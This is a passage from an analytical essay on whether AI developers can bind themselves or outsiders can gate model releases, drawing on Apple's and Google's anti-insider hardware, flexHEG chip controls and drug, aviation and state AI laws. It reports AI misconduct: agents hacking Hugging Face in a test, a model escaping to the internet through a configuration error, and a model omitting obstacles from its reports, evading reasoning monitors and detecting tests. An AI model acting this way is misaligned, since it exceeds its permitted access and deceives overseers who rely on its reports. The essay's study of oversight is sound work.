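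Version 3.0 replaced the pledge with published safety goals, the Risk Reports, and a requirement that the board and the Trust give approval in some cases. It also recommended that the whole industry protect its models against insiders up to and including the chief executive. Because Anthropic can change the text at any time, thezvi considered the policy a plan that depends on trust, not a set of commitments.

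Anthropic announced the amendment itself. The company faced a good deal of criticism but no formal penalty. The pledge had been voluntary, and it lasted until the company's leaders no longer thought it was wise.

### OpenAI stops some of its work on Astra

Developers have also held back work to their own disadvantage. In early August 2026, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems with little or no human help. OpenAI introduced stricter security requirements and paused any work involving Astra that didn't meet them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

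Later that month the company announced a wider halt. It had put a two-week pause on training meant to prepare models for release, and its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, was still on hold. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that many Astra and cybersecurity projects were also still paused. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said researchers would have to wait as long as it took to meet the requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

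These requirements seem to have constrained OpenAI's researchers, who couldn't continue just because a project was important or late. It is less clear whether the company followed its published framework, which required it to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards that such a model needed. In August OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical, so it could stop the work that failed the new requirements and continue the rest.

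OpenAI had also said in the framework that it expected to update its rules before any of its models reached the Critical level. But it was still rewriting them when Astra might already have reached that level. The people setting the standard therefore knew which model had to meet it and how much a delay would cost.

The halt came after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test in July. OpenAI said that Astra played no part in the attack and that its tighter rules were more than a response to it. But the attack was a serious embarrassment that gave OpenAI's leaders a strong reason to be cautious, and there is no way to know whether they would have stopped so much work without it.

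### One Astra held back, the next released

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. At the end of the month, it confirmed that it would not release an update, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company wasn't satisfied with how well the model stayed within the limits of its authority or how it told users about its work.

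This is the clearest case of a release gate that held. OpenAI delayed a finished product while it faced strong competitors and was raising money from investors. It gave a specific reason for the delay, which concerned the model's behavior as well as its capabilities.

About seven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity, according to its safety report, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. It was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public at the High level for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The company said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

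GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model reported its own work. On at least one measure of this, GPT-6.2, released in November, did worse than the model OpenAI had released in September. GPT-6.2 might still have been a large improvement on GPT-6.1, and OpenAI may have judged it on dozens of other tests. Without GPT-6.1's results and the passing score, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 met the original standard or OpenAI lowered it.

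In a separate incident on 20 September, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company then also halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on OpenAI's November statement. It has since built a control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in mid-November that training had only recently resumed, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access. That is hard to reconcile with an 11-day halt, unless the company restarted in stages.

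### Anthropic pauses without a pledge

Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic chose to delay the start of its next model's training from November to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that no particular incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January.

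The company planned to use the time to move well over 100 people towards security, alignment and monitoring. It also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to help develop later ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still described a general halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable, but argued that the industry had to slow down.

Reports differ on how much Anthropic held back from customers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, the pause covers only some of these models and will last until the company gets better at detecting and preventing misuse.

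Amodei thinks the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a substantial delay. Anthropic had also sold shares to the public only 11 days earlier. Its share price rose by almost 16% on the day of the announcement, so investors don't seem to have punished the company, although one day's trading is weak evidence of why they bought.

Anthropic's policy, as revised in April, leaves it free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The November delay shows that a company can exercise restraint without a binding rule. It does not guarantee restraint in the next decision, when the same leaders or their successors might weigh the competition differently.

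A company that holds back a release still has the model in-house. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), relaying an Axios investigation, reported that staff at both companies had found some unreleased models harder to control and thought some might never reach the public. Anthropic pointed out that keeping a model in-house doesn't remove the danger.

### Cases that never come to light

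In the table, "held" means that a developer stopped or delayed something because of safety.

| Case | Route or result | Who noticed | Consequence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model discussed by Altman and Murati | Alleged reclassification | Murati | The safety board reviewed the model | One witness, under oath |
| Grok, February 2025 | Skipped review | Users | xAI reversed the change | Strong on the change, weak on the motive |
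| Grok, May 2025 | Skipped review | Users | xAI published the instructions and promised more checks | Strong on the change, weak on who was responsible |
| Anthropic's security footnote, May 2025 | Amendment | Anthropic published it | A narrower standard, eight days before a launch | Strong on the text, weak on the reason |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Alleged reclassification | The Midas Project | A public dispute | Public documents that support two readings |
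| Anthropic's version 3.0, February 2026 | Amendment | Anthropic announced it | Criticism, but no formal penalty | Strong |
| Work on Astra, August 2026 | Held in part | OpenAI announced it | Some work stopped for weeks | The company's own account |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Held | OpenAI's testers | No release, and a successor seven weeks later | OpenAI confirmed it but didn't publish the test results |
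| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Held by choice | Anthropic announced it | At least six weeks' delay | The company's own account |

In the last three cases, the leaders themselves decided to stop. None of them is known to have wanted a release that the gate then prevented, so these cases don't show whether a control can bind the leadership. Murati's account comes closest, and the safeguard in it was a senior colleague who didn't rely on the chief executive's word.

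These cases don't show how often developers override their gates. A company has good reason to announce that it held back a dangerous model, but little reason to announce that it let one through. Suppose developers overrode a gate 40 times and held back a model 10 times. If one in ten overrides leaked and the companies announced eight of the ten holds, the public would hear of four overrides and eight holds, so holds would seem twice as common as overrides even though overrides were four times as common.

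The bias can also run the other way. Journalists and former employees are more interested in a broken promise than in a routine review that worked, and a company may keep quiet about a cancelled model to hide its plans from competitors. The record also overrepresents the companies that publish the most. Anthropic appears in the table twice for amendments largely because it logs them, while Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear, which could mean that they followed their rules or that nobody outside saw them break any.

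Lawsuits can bring out documents and sworn testimony that a company would not publish. But each side chooses what to show the court, and an allegation isn't a finding. California's suit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents involving a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Even if the state proves all of them, the total won't show how many releases went through properly or how many other incidents left no record.

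## Can a developer make itself technically unable to override?

In each case where an AI company held back a model, its leaders could have chosen to release it. A developer that wanted to bind its leaders more firmly could try to build a system that it can't override, even if it later wants to. Apple has done this in several products.

To judge any such arrangement, it helps to ask which act it prevents, who can check that it works, and whether the developer can undo it in the next version.

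### The phone Apple could have opened

In December 2015, two attackers killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The FBI recovered a locked iPhone 5c that one of them, Syed Farook, had used. An iPhone slows down repeated guesses at its passcode and can erase its data after ten wrong ones. Ten guesses have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a random four-digit code. Without those limits, a computer making ten guesses a second could try all 10,000 codes in about 17 minutes.

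In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a locked iPhone. According to Apple's *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), the FBI wanted a new version of the iPhone's operating system that left out several security features and let investigators enter passcodes electronically. Apple didn't know the passcode, but it could update the software without one. Star-Telegram's *Apple said to be working on an iPhone even it can’t hack* (2016) explained that Apple had built this ability into every iPhone to make faulty phones easier to repair. The FBI couldn't install its own version because iPhones accept only software that Apple has signed.

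The government said it wanted to use the software once, on one phone. Apple compared the software to a master key for hundreds of millions of locks. The signing process partly supports both claims. Apple's *Secure software updates* describes how the company's server adds a phone's unique number to each authorisation, so a copy signed for Farook's phone shouldn't install on any other, even if it were stolen. But Apple would still have the code and the signing key, and another court could order it to sign a copy for a different phone.

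Apple refused, and the FBI got into the phone with a tool from an unidentified third party (Fortune, 2016). So even if a developer can no longer open a device, someone else may find a flaw that lets them in.

The security researcher Jonathan Zdziarski told reporters that Apple had never before treated itself as a threat its phones had to withstand. A court can order a company to use a power it has, but the order achieves nothing if the company has already given up that power. A government can still demand that the next product work differently.

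### Cards in a blender

Apple had already given up a similar power over customers' backups. Ivan Krstić, its head of security engineering, described the system at a conference in August 2016.

Customers who lose their phones need a way to recover their saved passwords. If Apple encrypted each backup with the customer's passcode alone, its own computers could quickly try every passcode. Apple therefore uses hardware security modules to check the passcode. The phone encrypts the backup key in a record that only these modules can decrypt, and the customer must prove to them that they know the passcode. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, the modules destroy the record after ten failed attempts.

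The modules work in groups of five in case some break down. If each counted failures separately, an attacker could make ten guesses at each one, or 50 in all. *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security* (Krstić, 2016) explained that a majority of the group has to agree before each attempt. Any two majorities of five share at least one module, and that module has a record of the earlier failures, so an attacker can't get extra guesses by splitting the group.

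Anyone who could replace the program the modules run could remove the limit on guesses. A new program needs a signature, and signing it required a set of smart cards, which three organisations within Apple kept in separate safes in tamper-evident bags. Before the system went into service, members of all three met in a secure facility and compared the serial numbers on the bags and cards. They declared that nobody had made any other cards, then destroyed the cards in a blender.

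The cryptographer Matthew Green concluded on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2016) that about the only thing Apple could still do to the modules was wipe them. This would destroy the keys and every record that depended on them. The drawback is that Apple can't repair a mistake in the program without wiping the modules and starting again. Most customers could then make a new backup from their phones, but anyone who had just lost a phone might lose the passwords too.

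Outsiders can't check much of this. The people who vouched for the destruction worked for Apple, and Green noted that their assurances about copies weren't quite foolproof. Dividing the cards among three organisations protects against a rogue department, but all three report to the same leadership. Inviting an independent witness would have taken little effort and made the ceremony more convincing.

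Commentators also disagreed about how much power Apple had given up. An article on the law and national security site Lawfare pointed out that the design still relied on keeping one private key secret. Schneier (2016), in *Apple's Cloud Key Vault*, replied that Apple would have to replace the modules to give the police access through the system. These claims are compatible, because the key exists but, with the cards gone, Apple has no known way to make the modules misuse it.

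Apple could, however, install new modules, keep the cards this time, and update customers' phones to send their backups to the new modules. A certificate in each phone's software identifies the genuine modules, but Apple writes that software. Destroying the cards therefore protects only the backups that customers made before such an update.

### Updates that need the owner's passcode

Google tried to remove the weakness that the FBI wanted to use. *Insider attack resistance* (Willden, 2018) describes the protection in Google's Pixel 2 phone. Google worried that someone might threaten or trick the employees who could sign new firmware, the basic software inside a chip.

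In the Pixel 2, a security chip checks the owner's password and limits the rate of guessing. Updating the firmware that does this normally requires the correct password, even if Google has signed the new version. Someone without the password can force an update, for example to refurbish a returned phone, but this wipes the secrets needed to decrypt the owner's data.

This creates a problem for legitimate updates, since replacing the password-checking program also wipes its secrets. *Insider Attack Resistance in the Android Ecosystem* (Enigma conference slides, 2019) describes Google's solution, in which the phone installs the new program alongside the old one and moves the secrets across when the owner next uses them.

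iPhones seem to have lacked this protection in 2016. Techdirt's *Yes, The Backdoor That The FBI Is Requesting Can Work On Modern* quoted John Kelley, who had helped design the iPhone's security chip, as saying that changing its firmware wouldn't destroy the keys. Apple later introduced Sealed Key Protection, which Apple's *Protecting user data in the face of attack* lists for iPhones with the A11 chip or later ones.

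Apple's *Sealed Key Protection (SKP)* explains how a device's hardware takes a fingerprint of the software at startup and derives a key from it. Altered software has a different fingerprint, which produces the wrong key and leaves the data unreadable. Before a legitimate update, the hardware re-encrypts the necessary secret so that the new software's fingerprint will unlock it.

Apple also lists software updates among the operations that always require the passcode. But it describes the threat mainly as an attacker who changes the software, whereas Google explicitly says its lock is meant to resist Google's own signing staff.

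The owner's consent is a weak check on what an update contains. Krstić's slides show a phone that asks for the passcode in the afternoon and installs the update at three in the morning. People enter their passcodes because they want the latest version, and few could judge the code even if they saw it, so most would approve an ordinary update in which the developer had hidden a harmful change.

Requiring a passcode therefore works best when a thief or the police have a locked phone and the owner isn't there to cooperate. Outsiders can confirm that ordinary updates ask for the passcode, but they can't easily test what a malicious update signed by the manufacturer would do, since only the manufacturer can sign one. The manufacturer could also leave the protection out of its next phone, or remove it from an existing one with an update that the owner approves.

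### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

A locked phone can keep its data encrypted, but an AI model has to read a request to answer it. Apple runs its larger models on servers, and in 2024 it announced Private Cloud Compute, a system meant to prevent even its own staff from reading what customers send. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes how the customer's phone checks the server before sending it anything.

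1. Apple lists a fingerprint of each release of the server software in a public log. It can add entries to the log but can't remove one without outsiders being able to detect it.
2. When a server starts, its hardware loads only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server. Nobody can add more code while it is running. Apple left out the remote login and debugging tools that administrators normally use in an emergency, and the server can send out only the kinds of log entry that Apple has approved in advance.
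3. The phone asks for a server through a relay that another company runs. The relay hides the phone's internet address, so the system that distributes requests has no identifying information with which to steer a particular customer to a particular server.
4. Each proposed server sends the phone a signed statement of the software it is running. The phone compares this with the public log. It also checks a certificate that Apple issues after inspecting the server's hardware, a process that an outside observer monitors.
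5. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers that have passed these checks can read it.
6. The server answers and deletes the request. Each time it restarts, it creates new random encryption keys for its storage and keeps none of the old ones, so anything left there becomes unreadable.

Suppose an Apple administrator wants to copy one politician's requests. The server has no remote login, and it won't load the administrator's own program unless it is signed. If Apple's leaders get a copying program signed, phones won't send requests to a server running it unless Apple lists the release in a public log, where anyone can see that a new release exists.

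Apple would also have to install the program widely to catch one person. If each phone encrypted its request for ten servers chosen at random from 1,000, a single server running the program would be among them only 1% of the time.

Outsiders have better evidence here than about the blender. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let anyone with a suitable Mac check the log, download a release and run it. But Apple promised to publish each release within 90 days of listing it, or once relevant software updates are available if that is sooner, so a bad release could run for weeks before researchers could examine it. Apple also publishes only some of the source code, so researchers would have to work mostly from the finished program, and even reviewers with the full source code often miss flaws.

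Apple can still run software that spies on its customers, but the design makes it hard to do so secretly. In the terms used for records, the servers' software is tamper-resistant against everyone below Apple's leadership, but only tamper-evident against Apple itself.

Software updates are a bigger problem. Google's Borg checks programs inside Google's own data centres, whereas Apple's equivalent check runs on the customer's phone. But Apple also writes the phone's software, so it could issue an update that no longer checks the log, or that accepts a second log nobody else can see. Researchers regularly examine new iPhone software and might notice such a change, but they would be less likely to notice a special version that Apple signed for one person's phone.

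An AI developer could use the same method to let customers confirm that a server is running the exact model a tester examined. This would make it harder to replace the model secretly after the test. It wouldn't restrict internal use, because the developer's own computers could send requests to any server its leaders chose.

A company can also withdraw a protection openly. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection in the United Kingdom (Connolly, Ptacek and Adrian, 2025). This optional feature encrypts most of a customer's online storage with keys that Apple doesn't have. Apple said it couldn't turn the feature off for existing users, who would have to do so themselves to keep their accounts. Apple still couldn't read their files, but it could make giving up the protection a condition of the service.

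Physical attacks have defeated many kinds of protected hardware, so all of these guarantees are weaker against someone who can get hold of the machine.

### Sharing the signing key with outsiders

Apple could not remove the phone's check on its own if phones accepted only updates that outsiders had also signed. For example, each phone could require signatures from Apple and any two of three outside key holders, such as a Swiss university, an Indian consumer group and a Brazilian security firm. Changing the list of key holders would have to require the same signatures. Otherwise, Apple could remove the outside holders in one update and then issue any other update it wanted.

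In a lighter version, outsiders only make sure that nothing happens in secret. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta et al., 2016) proposes that devices reject any signed statement, such as a software update, unless a large group of independent witnesses has also signed it. The witnesses check that the statement is on the public record, but they don't have to judge whether it is wise. In a test, more than 8,000 witnesses signed a statement in under two seconds. This would prevent a court or a company from having a secret update signed for one phone, but it wouldn't stop a harmful update that everyone could see.

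Holders who can refuse give stronger protection but need the skill and time to examine each update. A slow holder delays urgent security fixes, and if two of the three lose their keys, the phone can never receive another update. Anyone can verify the signatures, but it is harder to verify that the holders are independent, particularly if the developer pays them. The developer could not use a software update to remove this arrangement without the holders' consent, but it could sell its next phone with a different list.

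Sharing keys is less convincing for the weights of an AI model. A developer could encrypt the weights and divide the key among outsiders, but it had the unencrypted weights during training. As with Apple's smart cards, nobody can prove that it didn't keep a copy. Sharing keys works best for a power that the developer has never held alone.

### Delays that a machine enforces

A compulsory delay takes less power away from the developer, which can still make any change, but only after announcing it and waiting. For example, a phone could refuse to install an update until the log had listed it for 14 days. The phone would need to take the date from the log's signed entries, because the developer might be able to reset the phone's own clock.

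The value of the wait depends on what other people can do during it. If outsiders have a 10% chance each day of finding a hidden flaw, their chance of finding it within 14 days is about 77%. If hardly anyone is looking and the daily chance is 1%, the chance over 14 days is about 13%. Nobody caught Compound's faulty change during the wait, and the same waiting rule then delayed the repair.

Some people can use the time to leave. L2BEAT, a website that rates networks built on top of the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, reserves its highest grade for those that give users at least 30 days to withdraw their money before an unwanted change. Leaving works well when the change threatens only the system's own users, but it doesn't help a hospital that might be hit by a cyberattack using somebody else's AI model. To protect the hospital, someone has to be able to cancel the change before it takes effect.

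An exception for urgent repairs would weaken the delay, because a developer in a hurry could call any change urgent. One solution is to combine the delay with shared keys. The developer could make a change alone after 14 days, or immediately if two outside holders also signed. The holders would then be needed only in emergencies.

Any change to the length of the delay has to be delayed too, or the developer could set it to zero. A developer willing to wait once can still remove the delay permanently, but it can't do so quickly or secretly if a machine it doesn't control enforces the wait. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help develop later ones would meet this standard only if its leaders had no way to shorten it.

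### Rules built into AI chips

An AI developer's leaders can do a great deal on the company's own computers, which customers' phones do not check. Some researchers therefore want to build controls into the chips that train and run AI models.

The best-known proposal is flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple set out in an interim report in 2024 and a three-part series in 2025. FlexHEGs would add a "guarantee processor" to each AI chip to monitor how people use the chip and check that use against a set of rules. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The design would be open for anyone to inspect.

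The rules could limit the computing used in a training run, or allow a model to run only under certain conditions. Suppose the chips run a model only if an outside tester has signed its fingerprint. A chief executive who wanted to use an untested model inside the company could order the engineers to load it, but the guarantee processor would find no signature and block it. In the version the series examines most closely, the processor sits directly in the path of data entering and leaving the chip. This is an attempt to meet Anderson's condition that every request must go through the mechanism.

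The guarantees are "flexible" because somebody can update the rules, which is sensible given how quickly AI changes. Whom the rules constrain therefore depends on who signs the updates. If the AI developer can sign them alone, the chips don't bind its leaders. If the chip maker can, it gets the root authority instead. The 2025 series also considers agreements between countries, which would presumably want a say in any change to the rules.

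In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie proposed a narrower design in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip would each check for a valid licence, and the chip would work only while it had one. Each licence would be tied to a new random number from the chip, so nobody could reuse an old licence. The design controls whether the chip runs at all, without identifying what it is computing. But whoever issues the licences could shut down a rival company's or country's data centres, so many buyers would be reluctant to accept the design.

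Companies have built some of the parts. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip announced in 2022, supports confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's administrators. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed optional software that could estimate which country a chip was in. Neither enforces rules about training or using AI models. The complete flexHEG system was still a design when the 2025 series came out.

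An open design also doesn't prove that a particular chip follows it. Inspectors could take some chips apart, but they would need a fairly large sample. If 1% of a big shipment had been secretly altered, examining 50 chips would find an altered one only about 40% of the time. Examining 300 would raise this to about 95%.

A developer could bypass controls on new chips by using older ones. Suppose it has 100,000 chips with the controls and 10,000 without. A training run that takes 30 days on the controlled chips would take about 300 days on the others, which is probably too slow to be worthwhile. But running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the developer's leaders could still use an untested model internally on the old chips. For some years after the controls are introduced, they would therefore restrict training much more than internal use.

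### Publishing the weights

A developer can give up control over a model today, without any special hardware, by publishing its weights. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The developer can't withdraw those copies, alter them or decide who uses them. It can forbid some uses in a licence, but the model still runs for people who ignore it. Users can check that their copies match the published fingerprint. The released model stays in circulation even if the developer releases a newer version or keeps its next model private.

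Publishing also ends the developer's power to prevent harm. Users can remove the model's safeguards, and the filters and monitoring on the developer's own servers don't apply to their copies.

The release gate is then the developer's last control, and the tests it relies on are becoming less dependable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. A developer that discovers such an ability after publishing the weights can warn people about it but can't switch the model off.

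## Can someone outside the developer hold the gate?

Apple chose to limit its own powers. If a developer's leaders won't do the same, someone outside has to control release and access. An outsider can only do this well with enough information to judge the product and enough power to stop it. It also matters who pays the outsider and what happens if the developer refuses to cooperate.

### How medicines reach the market

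In the United States, a company can't legally sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The company submits its trial results, including data on individual patients, and the FDA's statisticians often redo the analysis. Inspectors can visit the factory and the hospitals that ran the trials. If the company sells the drug without approval, the government can seize the drug and prosecute those responsible.

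The gate was once much weaker, because under a 1938 law a drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In September 1960, Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. She still hadn't approved the drug more than a year later, when doctors abroad linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide.

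While Kelsey was reviewing the application, the company gave more than 2.5 million tablets of the drug to over 1,000 American doctors for what it described as research. The FDA later counted 17 affected babies in the United States, and some of their mothers had taken these samples. The company took this risk before the gate applied, as an AI developer does when it uses an untested model internally.

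Congress addressed both weaknesses in 1962. It required the FDA to actively approve each drug and gave the agency more control over experiments on people.

Fees from drug companies fund well over half of the FDA's medicine reviews, and an application with clinical data costs more than $4 million. This gives the FDA a financial interest in keeping the industry reasonably happy. But companies must pay the fees even if the FDA rejects their applications, and they can't apply to a friendlier American regulator instead.

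### Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has similar power over aircraft, since airlines can't fly a new model until the agency certifies its design. But the FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. From 2009 Boeing had a broad version of this arrangement, in which it selected and managed the employees itself. The FAA office that oversaw these roughly 1,500 employees had a few dozen staff.

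Boeing's 737 MAX had software called MCAS, which pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In 2016 Boeing made MCAS much more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA officials didn't know about the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

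An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, which a House committee published in 2020, 39% of the employees doing the FAA's work reported undue pressure. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted the only one who stood trial.

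The FAA kept its legal power to refuse to approve the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for much of the information it needed to use that power. The people checking Boeing's work also depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions. Delegation makes sense because the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft best and the FAA couldn't check every part itself. Delegation is much riskier when the manufacturer can also decide which changes the regulator hears about.

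A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the company employees who do its work and prohibited managers from interfering with them, but an expert panel found in 2024 that retaliation was still possible under Boeing's new structure. The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. In September 2025 it let Boeing issue some of these certificates again, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks.

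### The committee that can halt an OpenAI release

In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. A nonprofit kept control of it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The memorandum confirms that the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can order safety measures, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems". The committee can do so even if the model meets the company's own thresholds for release. The corporation must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. When directors decide such questions, they may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits.

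This is a stronger check than the one described in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which gives the chief executive the final decision. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that opposed the restructuring, pointed out in September that OpenAI still hadn't updated the framework to mention the committee's power.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Musk's lawsuit that it had formally asked for a delay twice and that its questions had held up models at other times. He said nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that someone at OpenAI other than the chief executive can hold up a release. But there are no details of the committee's concerns, and if the leaders accepted every request, its power hasn't been tested against a refusal.

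The committee's status as an outsider is also debatable. Its members are directors of the OpenAI nonprofit, and in September 2026 Kolter was the only nonprofit director who didn't also sit on the corporation's board. The memorandum required a second such director within a year of the restructuring, and Delaware secured the same condition, according to its Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the corporation, so its part-time directors may depend on the people they are supposed to check.

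Bonta can't veto releases himself. Senior people at the corporation must be available to meet his office every quarter, and he can hire experts at the nonprofit's expense, but only to review major changes such as a sale of control. The nonprofit must warn him before materially changing the committee's authority. The memorandum doesn't explicitly let him block such a change, but it states that the committee "will continue to have" its power to halt releases. He could ask a San Francisco court to enforce that commitment, and neither party can end the agreement alone.

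LAist quoted Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett as expecting a "pretty active role" for the committee. Outsiders can't easily tell how active it is, because OpenAI hasn't explained which decisions it considers to be about safety and security.

### California asks for a report

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It requires a developer to publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The report summarises the developer's risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators, but no state official has to read it before the release.

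The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks, and requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 53 minutes, so the penalty alone won't deter it from a profitable launch. Bad publicity, or having to explain the violation in court, may worry it more.

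SB 53's reporting rule has a large gap. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, but these mostly involve deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that OpenAI therefore had no duty to report the Hugging Face attack. Whether a hacking test is "designed to elicit" deception is debatable, but the developer makes that judgement first, so it can keep an incident from the state by classifying it as something else.

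In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's head of global affairs also wanted a national law with a mechanism for pausing development. The company had opposed the state's first attempt at a frontier AI law, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

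### New York removes a ban and Illinois adds an audit

New York came closer to a legal gate with an earlier version of its RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction and for penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations (Orrick, 2026). The developer would still have assessed the risk first, but a court could have overruled it.

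Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed both the ban and a requirement for annual outside audits. The maximum penalty fell to $3 million. The law now mostly requires developers to publish plans and reports, as California's does.

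New York has a new office to enforce its AI safety law. Fees on developers fund the office, which can make rules. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

Illinois adopted the audit requirement that New York dropped. Under the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor gets unredacted documents, assesses the developer's internal controls, and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks. The developer must publish the report with redactions. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald.

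The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. This is better than Boeing's arrangement, because the auditor doesn't work for the company being checked. But the auditor may want the job again next year, and the law doesn't prevent a developer from replacing a strict one. The auditor also checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass easily.

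Illinois has one provision that stops a release. From January 2027, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement covers names, addresses and owners, but not whether the model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year.

### The European Union can order a withdrawal

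The EU's AI Act doesn't require approval before the release of a general-purpose model either. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. Developers that follow the voluntary code of practice also send the Commission's AI Office a safety report around the time of release.

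The Commission has much stronger powers once it has a concern. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the source code. Article 93 lets it request that a developer restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is higher.

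These powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2026. They work best for a model hosted on the developer's own servers, since nobody can recall published weights.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk products, and some of these products need a certificate from an outside body before sale. The certificate covers a particular use, such as biometric identification, and doesn't control the release of the general model behind it.

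### A White House accord and evaluators inside the building

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* notes that it isn't legally binding, so a company that ignores it risks embarrassment and perhaps losing the government's goodwill.

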